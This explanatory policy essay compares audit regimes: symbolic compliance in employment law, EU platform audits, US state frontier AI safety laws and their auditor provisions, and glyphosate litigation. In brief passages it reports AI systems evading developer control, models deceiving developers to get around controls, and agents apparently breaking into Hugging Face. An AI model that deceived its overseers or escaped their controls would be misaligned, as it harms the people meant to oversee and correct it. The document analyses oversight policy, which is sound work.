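### Edelman and symbolic compliance

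In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman brought together decades of her research on how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination but did not specify in detail what employers had to do. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices, which they recommended as protection against lawsuits. Over time these measures came to look like what the law required. Judges then began to treat them as evidence that an employer was fair, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the content of the law comes partly from the organizations it is supposed to regulate. Symbolic compliance is when an employer adopts the visible measures but otherwise carries on as before.

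Her evidence included a survey of 346 organizations about when they had created such offices and rules. She and her colleagues also studied a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges deferred to employers' structures more often over time. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it had one such structure, a reasonable complaint procedure, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use it. The opinions are not a measure of how much discrimination there was, so some of the employers that judges deferred to may have deserved it.

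Parts of the New York record fit Edelman's account. The law was vague about which software it covered, and employers interpreted it in their own favor. One software vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit omitted basic figures. DCWP behaved rather like the judges she describes when it reviewed 32 posted audits and found almost nothing wrong.

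The employers Edelman studied rushed to adopt visible forms of compliance, but most New York employers did not. The likely reason is that an equal opportunity office makes an employer look good in court, while a bias audit can produce a number that makes it look bad. New York's record therefore supports her point about who interprets a vague law more strongly than it supports her account of how compliance spreads.

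Connecticut may provide a better test of the final step in Edelman's theory, in which courts defer. Under the state's law, using hiring software is no defense to a discrimination claim, but evidence of anti-bias testing can be considered. If judges accept favorable results from such testing without asking how many applicants were missing from it, they will be deferring as her theory predicts.

### Power and the comfort of an audit

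In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, tried to explain why auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. He argued that governments and investors want assurance about work they cannot observe or judge for themselves. Auditors usually cannot judge it either, so they check the organization's records and internal controls instead. The organization then reshapes its work to produce records that are easy to check. In *Auditing of AI* (2023), Mökander summarizes Power as saying that the main function of an audit is to produce comfort. When an audited organization fails, people usually conclude that it needed a better audit, so auditing keeps spreading.

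Power drew mostly on British examples from the 1980s and 1990s. They show how auditing spread and how organizations adapted to it, but he did not compare audited organizations with similar unaudited ones. His evidence is therefore stronger for his account of why audits are popular than for the claim that they do no good.

When New York's law took effect, some news outlets reassured readers that companies would have to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", but the law required no such proof. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Critics responded by proposing better audits, much as Power would expect.

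The reassurance did not last. Within two years press coverage had shifted to how many employers were ignoring the law, and the employers that hid their audits were clearly not reassured by them. New York's auditors also count which applicants get through, which is closer to checking the work itself than most of the audits Power described. His theory that audits spread mainly because they reassure people also does not easily explain Connecticut's decision to do without them.

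### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to what Power had in mind. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an outside audit every year. The auditor has to examine whether the platform met specific duties, such as letting users report illegal content, and how it assessed and reduced "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public health. Unlike New York's auditors, the auditor must rate compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative rating makes the overall opinion negative.

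Before any of these audits appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional auditing firms would take over the field and, by standardizing it, eliminate its more ambitious ideas. The law requires platforms to assess their algorithms' risks without specifying how, which leaves them a lot of freedom.

The first reports came out in late 2024, and big accounting firms wrote many of them. The auditors found that platforms met most of the individual obligations they tested, but many platforms still got a negative opinion overall. Power's theory does not predict this, since a negative opinion from a firm the platform pays reassures nobody. But several auditors gave no conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, which were among the most disputed. The auditors mainly checked whether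 platforms had a reasonable process for assessing systemic risk, and did not run their own studies of whether, for example, a recommendation algorithm had distorted an election.

A platform that gets less than a positive opinion has a month to say what it will fix or to justify not following the auditor's recommendations. Platforms accepted some criticisms and disputed others. The first fine under the Act was €120 million against X in December 2025. It concerned X's paid verification badges, advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023 and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audits came out, so the audits did not start the case.

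### Whether better drafting would fix it

These problems may come from a weak law and poor enforcement in New York rather than from audits in general. Many of them look fixable. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place, in a standard format, and keep the old ones. The city could also require employers to declare which software they use, which would help show whether an employer with no audit was required to have one.

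The best evidence for the reply comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported that emissions were just under the legal limit when they were above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

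*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a formal model that suggests why this would carry over to AI. In the model, a vendor that controls much of the evidence about its own system, and whose customers cannot easily switch, does the visible minimum and spends too little on preventing harm. In a worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor takes no precautions and 37% with high switching costs and no independent audits. Making switching easier lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero. These figures come from assumed values, not data, and the zero in particular should not be taken literally. But the model does show that whether empty compliance is a sensible choice for a vendor can depend on the rules.

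The reply has a political weakness. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying helped shape the law's definition of hiring software, so the loophole was not simply a drafting accident. Companies that would lose from a stricter audit law would presumably lobby against it too.

Auditing also works better for some subjects than for others. In Gujarat, auditors measured a physical quantity against a legal limit, so an inspector could return to the factory and catch a false reading. Nobody can recheck a platform's effect on an election that way, and audits of frontier AI developers face a similar difficulty with rare catastrophes. Hiring is much closer to the Gujarat case, because an auditor can count who got an interview. New York could add a pass mark, but the council would first have to decide how much inequality between groups to tolerate and how to treat an employer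 with 20 applicants per group, whose software could fail by chance.

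## American laws requiring outside audits of frontier AI developers

New York City's hiring auditors could count the applicants who passed screening, but an auditor of a frontier AI developer has to examine how the company prepares for disasters that have not happened. California, New York and Illinois all have safety laws for frontier developers, but only Illinois requires an outside audit, starting in 2028. The evidence so far is therefore the wording of the laws, which differ considerably in what an auditor is meant to find out.

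### From reasonable care to disclosure

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year.

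Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. It lets a court decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough, but it sets no numerical target. After serious harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out the largest models even if they weren't used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law. The two differ mainly in what they require of developers.

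SB 53's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. A laboratory with billions in investment but few sales would be exempt from them. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, decides on releases, protects its model weights and manages risks from using models internally. The developer must also summarize its risk assessments at each launch, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The duty of care remains only in the preamble, which states that safety "will depend in part on frontier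 developers taking due care".

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

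Lobbying probably explains part of this shift. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has endorsed the newer state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But it also mattered that nobody could tell legislators what reasonable care with a frontier model consists of, since requiring disclosure lets a state regulate without answering that question.

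Disclosure alone doesn't let outsiders easily tell whether a company is doing what it published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General".

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) mostly copies the California and New York laws, but from January 2028 it also requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. This is the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

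The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all "materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, although the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain what the audit examined.

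Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets or security. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to have some.

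The Act doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general can sue a company that broke its own framework for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Injured people can't sue over a violation of the Act, but the Act doesn't change their existing rights, and an audit report that describes broken promises could help a plaintiff in an ordinary injury case.

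Illinois also requires large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement, starting in January 2027, before they can operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a license, but the Act doesn't let officials reject a complete statement because they think the model is dangerous.

### California regulates the auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two more bills about auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to work out by 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), no developer has to hire one. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

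Under California's AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must join a public registry from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors can't review systems they helped design, or assign someone who worked on the subject of the audit at the client within the past year. They must also disclose what they were unable to assess, which could have helped readers of New York's hiring audits, many of which drew on incomplete data. But the law doesn't require auditors to give their reports to anyone but the client.

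| Law | Who is covered | What an outsider must check | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Compliance, including reasonable care | State could sue |
| SB 53 (California, 2026) | Large frontier developers | Nothing | No audit, but the state can fine a developer that breaks its framework |
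| RAISE Act (New York, 2027) | Much the same | Nothing | Much the same |
| SB 315 (Illinois, audits from 2028) | Much the same | Compliance, including with the developer's own framework | Publication, and a possible fine |
| SB 813 (California, designations by 2028) | Auditors seeking designation | Nothing, since hiring one is voluntary | Nothing automatic, though an audit can be relevant in court |
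| AB 1405 (California, 2029) | Auditors of compliance with state law | Whether the client followed its own protocols, if within the audit's scope | Client receives the report |

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

A developer's framework has to address "catastrophic risk", which California and Illinois define in almost identical words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely tracked New York's definitions as well. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

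- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of more than 50 victims determines how bad an outcome must be before a developer has to plan for it. A company can't dismiss a biological attack that might injure 60 people as too small to be a catastrophe. Because the states copied one another, a developer can also write one framework for all of them. But the exact cutoff was a choice by legislators. The first version of the RAISE Act set it at 100 people, and SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number.

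The definition specifies the size of the disaster but not its probability, beyond calling the risk "material". The NRC's safety goals for reactors, by contrast, limited the chance of death. Suppose ten developers each accept a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years is about 40%. The laws set no maximum probability, so each company has to choose its own risk acceptance criterion, as under the EU's Code.

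It also leaves out many harms. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, each would probably count as a separate incident. A model that helped a human hacker black out a city would fall outside the clause on cyberattacks, because the hacker was directing it. SB 1047 had no such gap for attacks on critical infrastructure. A day without card payments might cost the economy billions without damaging much property. Discrimination is missing, and so is harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code must assess.

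One exclusion lets a developer disregard information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". For information that only AI models provide, a developer therefore could not use the comparison from the EU example, which measured added risk against an older model. It would have to compare the new model with search engines and textbooks, so the baseline would not rise with every release.

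Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. A developer has to report a near miss only if a model deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke such deception, and thereby showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's agents met these conditions when they broke into Hugging Face.

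### Three questions an auditor might answer

Suppose a developer's framework says it will hold back a model if more than half of untrained testers can use it to plan a procedure resembling a step in making a dangerous virus. In the test, 40% succeed, and the company launches. An auditor could try to answer any of these questions:

- **Did the developer follow its framework?** The auditor checks that the company ran the test properly and that the result was below the limit. Records, system logs and interviews should be enough.
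- **Is the framework adequate?** The auditor has to judge whether 50% is a defensible limit and whether this test is a good one. It can compare the framework with other companies' frameworks and with the research, but there is no agreed standard.
- **Is the model safe enough?** The auditor has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how many the safeguards would stop and how many victims there might be. Then someone has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

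Illinois requires auditors only to check whether a developer followed its own framework and to assess its internal controls, such as whether the managers in charge of safety have real authority. The framework must describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" thresholds and safeguards, and a company with a reckless threshold can meet that requirement by describing it accurately. AB 1405 similarly has auditors report whether a client "adhered to internal safety standards and protocols". An organization designated under SB 813 would have the expertise to judge a framework or a model, but would do so only if a developer chose to ask.

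SB 1047 would have covered all three questions with almost the same instruction as Illinois. Both require the auditor to check compliance with the section that contains the developer's duties. In SB 1047, that section also prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, so the auditor would almost certainly have had to judge the framework and the model. When legislators removed the duty of care, they also made the audit much narrower.

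The narrow question is still worth asking because a company racing a competitor may be tempted to shorten a test or ignore an inconvenient result, and an auditor can catch that without knowing how likely an epidemic is. It is also the only one of the three questions for which the auditor already has a written criterion.

Because the developer writes the criterion, it has a reason to promise little. A company that commits to four weeks of testing and does three has broken its framework and may be fined, but one that commits to "appropriate" testing and does one week is much harder to fault. Critics and customers do read these documents, so a very vague one could embarrass the company, but a lawyer trying to limit its legal exposure would recommend vague wording. That would be a form of symbolic compliance, which New York's hiring law also encouraged.

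Developers can also rewrite their frameworks, as they can under the EU's Code. Under both the California and Illinois laws, they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and justify it. A company could apparently loosen a threshold, launch a model and explain the change several weeks later.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much evidence supports an auditor's conclusion. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs an institute that promotes such audits, and many of his coauthors work for organizations that test or assess AI.

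At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. This level matches the best current practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-3, they make still fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, according to the paper.

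Even the best audit available today can't rule out deception by a determined developer, and readers of a clean report should know this. Illinois does not specify how thorough an audit must be. Its auditors must describe their methods and the information they reviewed, so an expert could often work out roughly how thorough they were, if the redactions allow it.

The levels measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond serious doubt that a company had followed its framework, even if the framework was terrible. Brundage and his coauthors want auditors to choose their own tests and to evaluate companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies. But developers themselves largely define best practice, as they do under the EU's Code.

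The paper also warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" because developers keep changing their systems, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It proposes that findings list the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change. A yearly Illinois report would be out of date long before the next one, though its findings about internal controls might last longer.

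### Private regulators and a safe harbor

SB 813 grew out of two more ambitious proposals. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the first in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and can't keep up with the technology. Under their proposal, a government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the license of any whose clients missed the targets.

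Private regulators competing for clients might compete to be lenient. The government can deter this by threatening to revoke their licenses, which works if it can measure outcomes. For self-driving cars, it can count crashes per million miles, and a lenient regulator would soon stand out. For engineered pandemics, it would have almost nothing to count and would have to judge regulators by their staff and methods instead. The criteria in SB 813 likewise concern expertise, conflicts of interest and methodology, and set no target for safety.

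Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a different incentive in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorize private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be optional, but certified developers would get a safe harbor from tort liability (the duty to pay for injuries) when customers misused their models. Ball thought lawsuits were a slow and unpredictable way to make AI policy, and that judges and juries would end up writing technical standards they didn't understand.

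This trade is better for the public when the harm is too large for the developer to pay for than when it is small. Suppose misuse of a model causes an epidemic that costs $1 trillion, and the developer has $100 billion. A court could make it pay at most a tenth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter it enough, and a strict certifier might do more to prevent the harm. With smaller harms, such as fraud against a few hundred people, the company could pay in full. A safe harbor would then take away a remedy that works and leave the victims dependent on a certifier they did not choose. The section on glyphosate discusses a related problem in the Supreme Court's *Durnell* ruling, about how far federal pesticide law displaces injury claims.

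Early versions of SB 813 contained a liability shield for certified developers. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's sponsor, and describes a January 2026 draft that would have created a state commission. The final law has neither the shield nor the commission. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of that system under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

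California therefore adopted the idea of officially recognized private assessors but left out Hadfield and Clark's requirement that developers hire one and Ball's main reward for doing so. Developers still have a modest incentive to hire one, since they can tell a jury that they were audited, though the plaintiff's lawyer will presumably ask what the auditor found.

### Capture, scope and remedies

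The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, criticized the enthusiasm for outside assessment in a September 2026 paper co-written by Miranda Bogen, who previously led responsible AI strategy at Meta. The paper warned of capture, in which an industry comes to control its overseers, and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from newcomers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). CDT also objected that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

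The state laws give some reason to worry about capture. Illinois developers pick and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. An auditor barred from having a financial interest in a developer still wants to be hired again. Auditors may also depend on a developer for access to its technology. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the attackers. This does not show that METR was lenient, and the investigation would have been expensive without the credits. But a state that wants independent auditors should probably be able to pay such costs itself.

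The objection that regulation protects large companies from smaller competitors seems weaker for these laws, because the framework and audit duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It could become stronger if customers, insurers or courts start to expect certification from every developer, since large companies can afford it much more easily than small ones.

CDT is right about what the audit laws omit. Discrimination already has its own laws, but New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that having a separate law doesn't guarantee enforcement. Someone could still object that an audit covering every social harm would cover none of them well.

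The hardest criticism to answer is that outside testers, as Bogen said, "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Who Can Say No?* that independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". They want an outside supervisor with authority to halt a system, and suggest publishing how many decisions a company changed after someone challenged them. That figure would be a useful addition to the Illinois reports. A developer that adopted none of its auditor's 20 recommendations would at least have to disclose that, which is roughly what Europe's Digital Services Act requires when a platform fails its audit.

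### The FRONTIER Act

A federal law could supply stronger remedies or override the state laws, and the main bill in Congress could do both. It began as part of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed auditors every six months to check compliance with their own safety plans. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 30 days could cost a developer $30 million, ten times Illinois's maximum fine for a repeat offense.

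In exchange, the draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, but left them free to regulate how people use the models. Both the ban on state rules and the federal audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Each developer would have had at most six audits, and fewer if licensing the auditors took time.

Lawmakers then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the act would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations. Trahan's office said the act would federalize the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI supports the bill.

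The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would let an official suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This partly answers Bogen's objection, since someone outside the company could stop it. But the power doesn't fit well with the audits. Even if an auditor found that a developer had skipped half of the tests in its safety plan, that would not show that a catastrophe was imminent, so the official could not suspend the model on that ground alone. The remaining sanction would be a fine. A rule that suspended a release until the developer had completed its promised tests would connect the audits to the power to suspend, without requiring anyone to prove how dangerous the model was.

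By December Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would preempt only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

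The new preemption clause would change federal law from a maximum standard for states into a minimum one. Illinois could keep its audit if it was at least as strict as the federal one, although strictness may be hard to compare. If the federal audit happened twice a year but stayed confidential, while the Illinois audit happened once a year and had to be public, a court would have to decide which was less strict. Illinois officials can also designate a federal law that requires equivalent audits, and a developer that obeys that law then satisfies the state law as well.

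Trahan's party will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. That is enough to pass the bill in the House without Obernolte's support, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and President Trump, who prefers self-policing, could veto it. Republicans stood to gain a ceiling on state laws from the original bargain, so replacing it with a floor may protect the public better but also make the bill harder to pass.

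## Glyphosate: a regulator and juries reach opposite answers

Congress has not decided how far a federal AI law should override state law, but it decided this for pesticide labels in 1972. In June 2026 the Supreme Court applied that decision to Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Roundup's usual active ingredient is glyphosate, the most widely used herbicide in the world. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which must register a pesticide before anyone can sell it, considers glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. However, a dozen juries have decided that Roundup caused someone's cancer, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, has settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion.

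### Two answers about cancer

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Its panel of 17 scientists found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people, mostly from studies of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. The panel also found sufficient evidence from animal experiments and strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA. The EPA re-examined the question and concluded in 2017 that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer in humans. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union have reached similar conclusions.

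The two agencies were partly answering different questions. IARC identifies hazards, substances that can cause cancer at some dose, and its categories reflect how strong the evidence is, not how many people will get ill. Later in 2015 it put red meat in the same category as glyphosate. A regulator also has to estimate risk, the chance of harm at the doses people receive. A weedkiller could be a hazard and still pose a negligible risk to someone who sprays a driveway twice a summer.

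But the distinction between hazard and risk explains only part of the disagreement, because the agencies also relied on different evidence and interpreted some of the same studies differently.

| | IARC, 2015 | EPA, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Glyphosate and the products that contain it | Mainly glyphosate alone |
| Studies | Published research and public reports | Published research and many unpublished company studies |
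| Lymphoma in people | Limited evidence of a link | Too little evidence to decide |
| Conclusion | Probably carcinogenic | Not likely to be carcinogenic |

In a 2019 paper, Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing Monsanto, compared the tests for DNA damage that each agency listed. He reported that 70% of the tests on IARC's list, mostly from peer-reviewed journals, had found damage. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished studies that companies had commissioned, and 99% of those had found none. Companies have an interest in negative results, but journals tend to prefer positive ones, so the gap doesn't show which list was more accurate.

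The studies of people conflict too. The largest followed more than 54,000 licensed pesticide users, mostly farmers, in Iowa and North Carolina. In 2018 its researchers reported no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, although they had to estimate recent use for about a third of participants, who hadn't answered a follow-up questionnaire. A year later another team combined these data with five smaller studies, concentrated on the most heavily exposed people, and estimated that their risk was 41% higher. The smaller studies had asked people who already had cancer what they used to spray, and such memories can be unreliable. Balter, a science journalist who interviewed both teams at length, calls the evidence ambiguous in *Does the most widely used herbicide on the planet cause human cancer?*

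Scientists at the National Institutes of Health published new reviews of the existing studies in November 2026. Geekweek's *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu. Znaleźli związek z rakiem krwi* reports that the reviews found links between glyphosate products and blood cancers in people, though not in every study, and evidence that the products can cause tumors in rodents. The EPA is also preparing a new assessment. It was expected by the end of the year according to the National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026), and early in 2027 according to Neeley's *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (2026).

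### From disputed evidence to a verdict

A court has to rule for one side even when the evidence is ambiguous. The plaintiff must first prove that the product can cause the disease in people at the doses they receive (general causation), and then that it caused this person's disease (specific causation). The plaintiff must show that each is more likely than not.

Both steps require expert witnesses, whom a judge screens before they testify to the jury. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether an expert's methods are reliable. Judges can ask whether anyone can test the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, and how often the method gives wrong results. Most states use a similar test. If experts on both sides pass, the jury chooses between them.

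Judge Vince Chhabria, who oversaw the federal Roundup lawsuits, ruled on general causation in July 2018. He thought the evidence "too equivocal" for a firm conclusion that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma. He also held that IARC's classification could not prove the plaintiffs' case by itself, because it did not address the doses people receive. But he let three of the plaintiffs' experts testify, finding their opinions shaky but admissible. He decided only that a jury could reasonably consider those opinions, without saying they were correct.

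Specific causation is harder to prove because a lymphoma caused by glyphosate looks like any other. Under the 41% estimate, if 100 people who never used glyphosate develop the disease, so do 141 people in an equally large group of heavy users. If glyphosate caused the difference, it caused 41 of those 141 cases, or 29%. That is less than half, so a heavy user with no other evidence would lose. A Canadian study from 2001 had estimated that the risk was 2.12 times as high for people who used glyphosate more than two days a year. By the same calculation, glyphosate would have caused 112 of every 212 cases, or 53%, and the same user would win. However, the Canadian estimate did not adjust for other pesticides these people had used.

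Experts usually also assess the individual plaintiff, listing the possible causes of the cancer and trying to rule out all but one. Courts can exclude this testimony too. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had not reliably ruled out obesity as the cause of a plaintiff's lymphoma.

A jury verdict for a heavy user doesn't necessarily contradict the EPA about ordinary use. The first plaintiff to win, a school groundskeeper named Dewayne Johnson, sprayed Roundup for a living and had been soaked in it. But his jury still had to accept general causation, meaning that the product can cause cancer, which the EPA doubted. In 2024 an Australian federal judge, sitting without a jury but applying the same more-likely-than-not standard, found in a class action over Roundup that the evidence did not prove that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

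### What the juries awarded

| Plaintiff and place of trial | Year | Jury's award | After later rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewayne Johnson, San Francisco | 2018 | $289 million | $20.5 million |
| Edwin Hardeman, San Francisco | 2019 | $80 million | $25 million |
| Alva and Alberta Pilliod, Oakland | 2019 | $2.06 billion | $87 million |
| Three plaintiffs, Jefferson City | 2023 | $1.56 billion | $611 million |
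| John Durnell, St. Louis | 2023 | $1.25 million | Supreme Court reversed |
| John McKivison, Philadelphia | 2024 | $2.25 billion | $400 million |

Most of the money in the largest awards was punitive damages, which punish a company for its conduct. The Constitution limits how far these can exceed the compensation for the injury, which was the main reason judges cut them. In Hardeman's case, for example, the jury awarded about $5 million in compensation and $75 million in punitive damages, and Chhabria reduced the punitive damages to $20 million. The reduction did not reopen the question of what had caused Hardeman's cancer.

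Monsanto also won many trials. WFTV's *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer caused cancer* reports that only a couple dozen of about 200,000 claims have reached juries, with mixed results. The win rate is not evidence about whether glyphosate causes cancer, because lawyers choose which cases to try and Bayer can settle the ones it expects to lose.

In November 2026 a Missouri judge approved a nationwide settlement of up to $7.25 billion, on top of the earlier ones. It covers people who are already ill and people who used Roundup before February 2026 and develop the disease later. Average payments will range from $10,000 for people diagnosed at 78 or older to $165,000 for some workers who became ill before 60. Gerson Smoger, a lawyer, objected that the terms bind future patients for decades with no chance of punitive damages while glyphosate stays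 on the market. Bayer admitted no wrongdoing, according to Mother Jones' *It just got harder to sue over glyphosate* (2026). Unless an appeal succeeds, the settlement will end most of the lawsuits without a ruling on the science.

### The finding that failed in court

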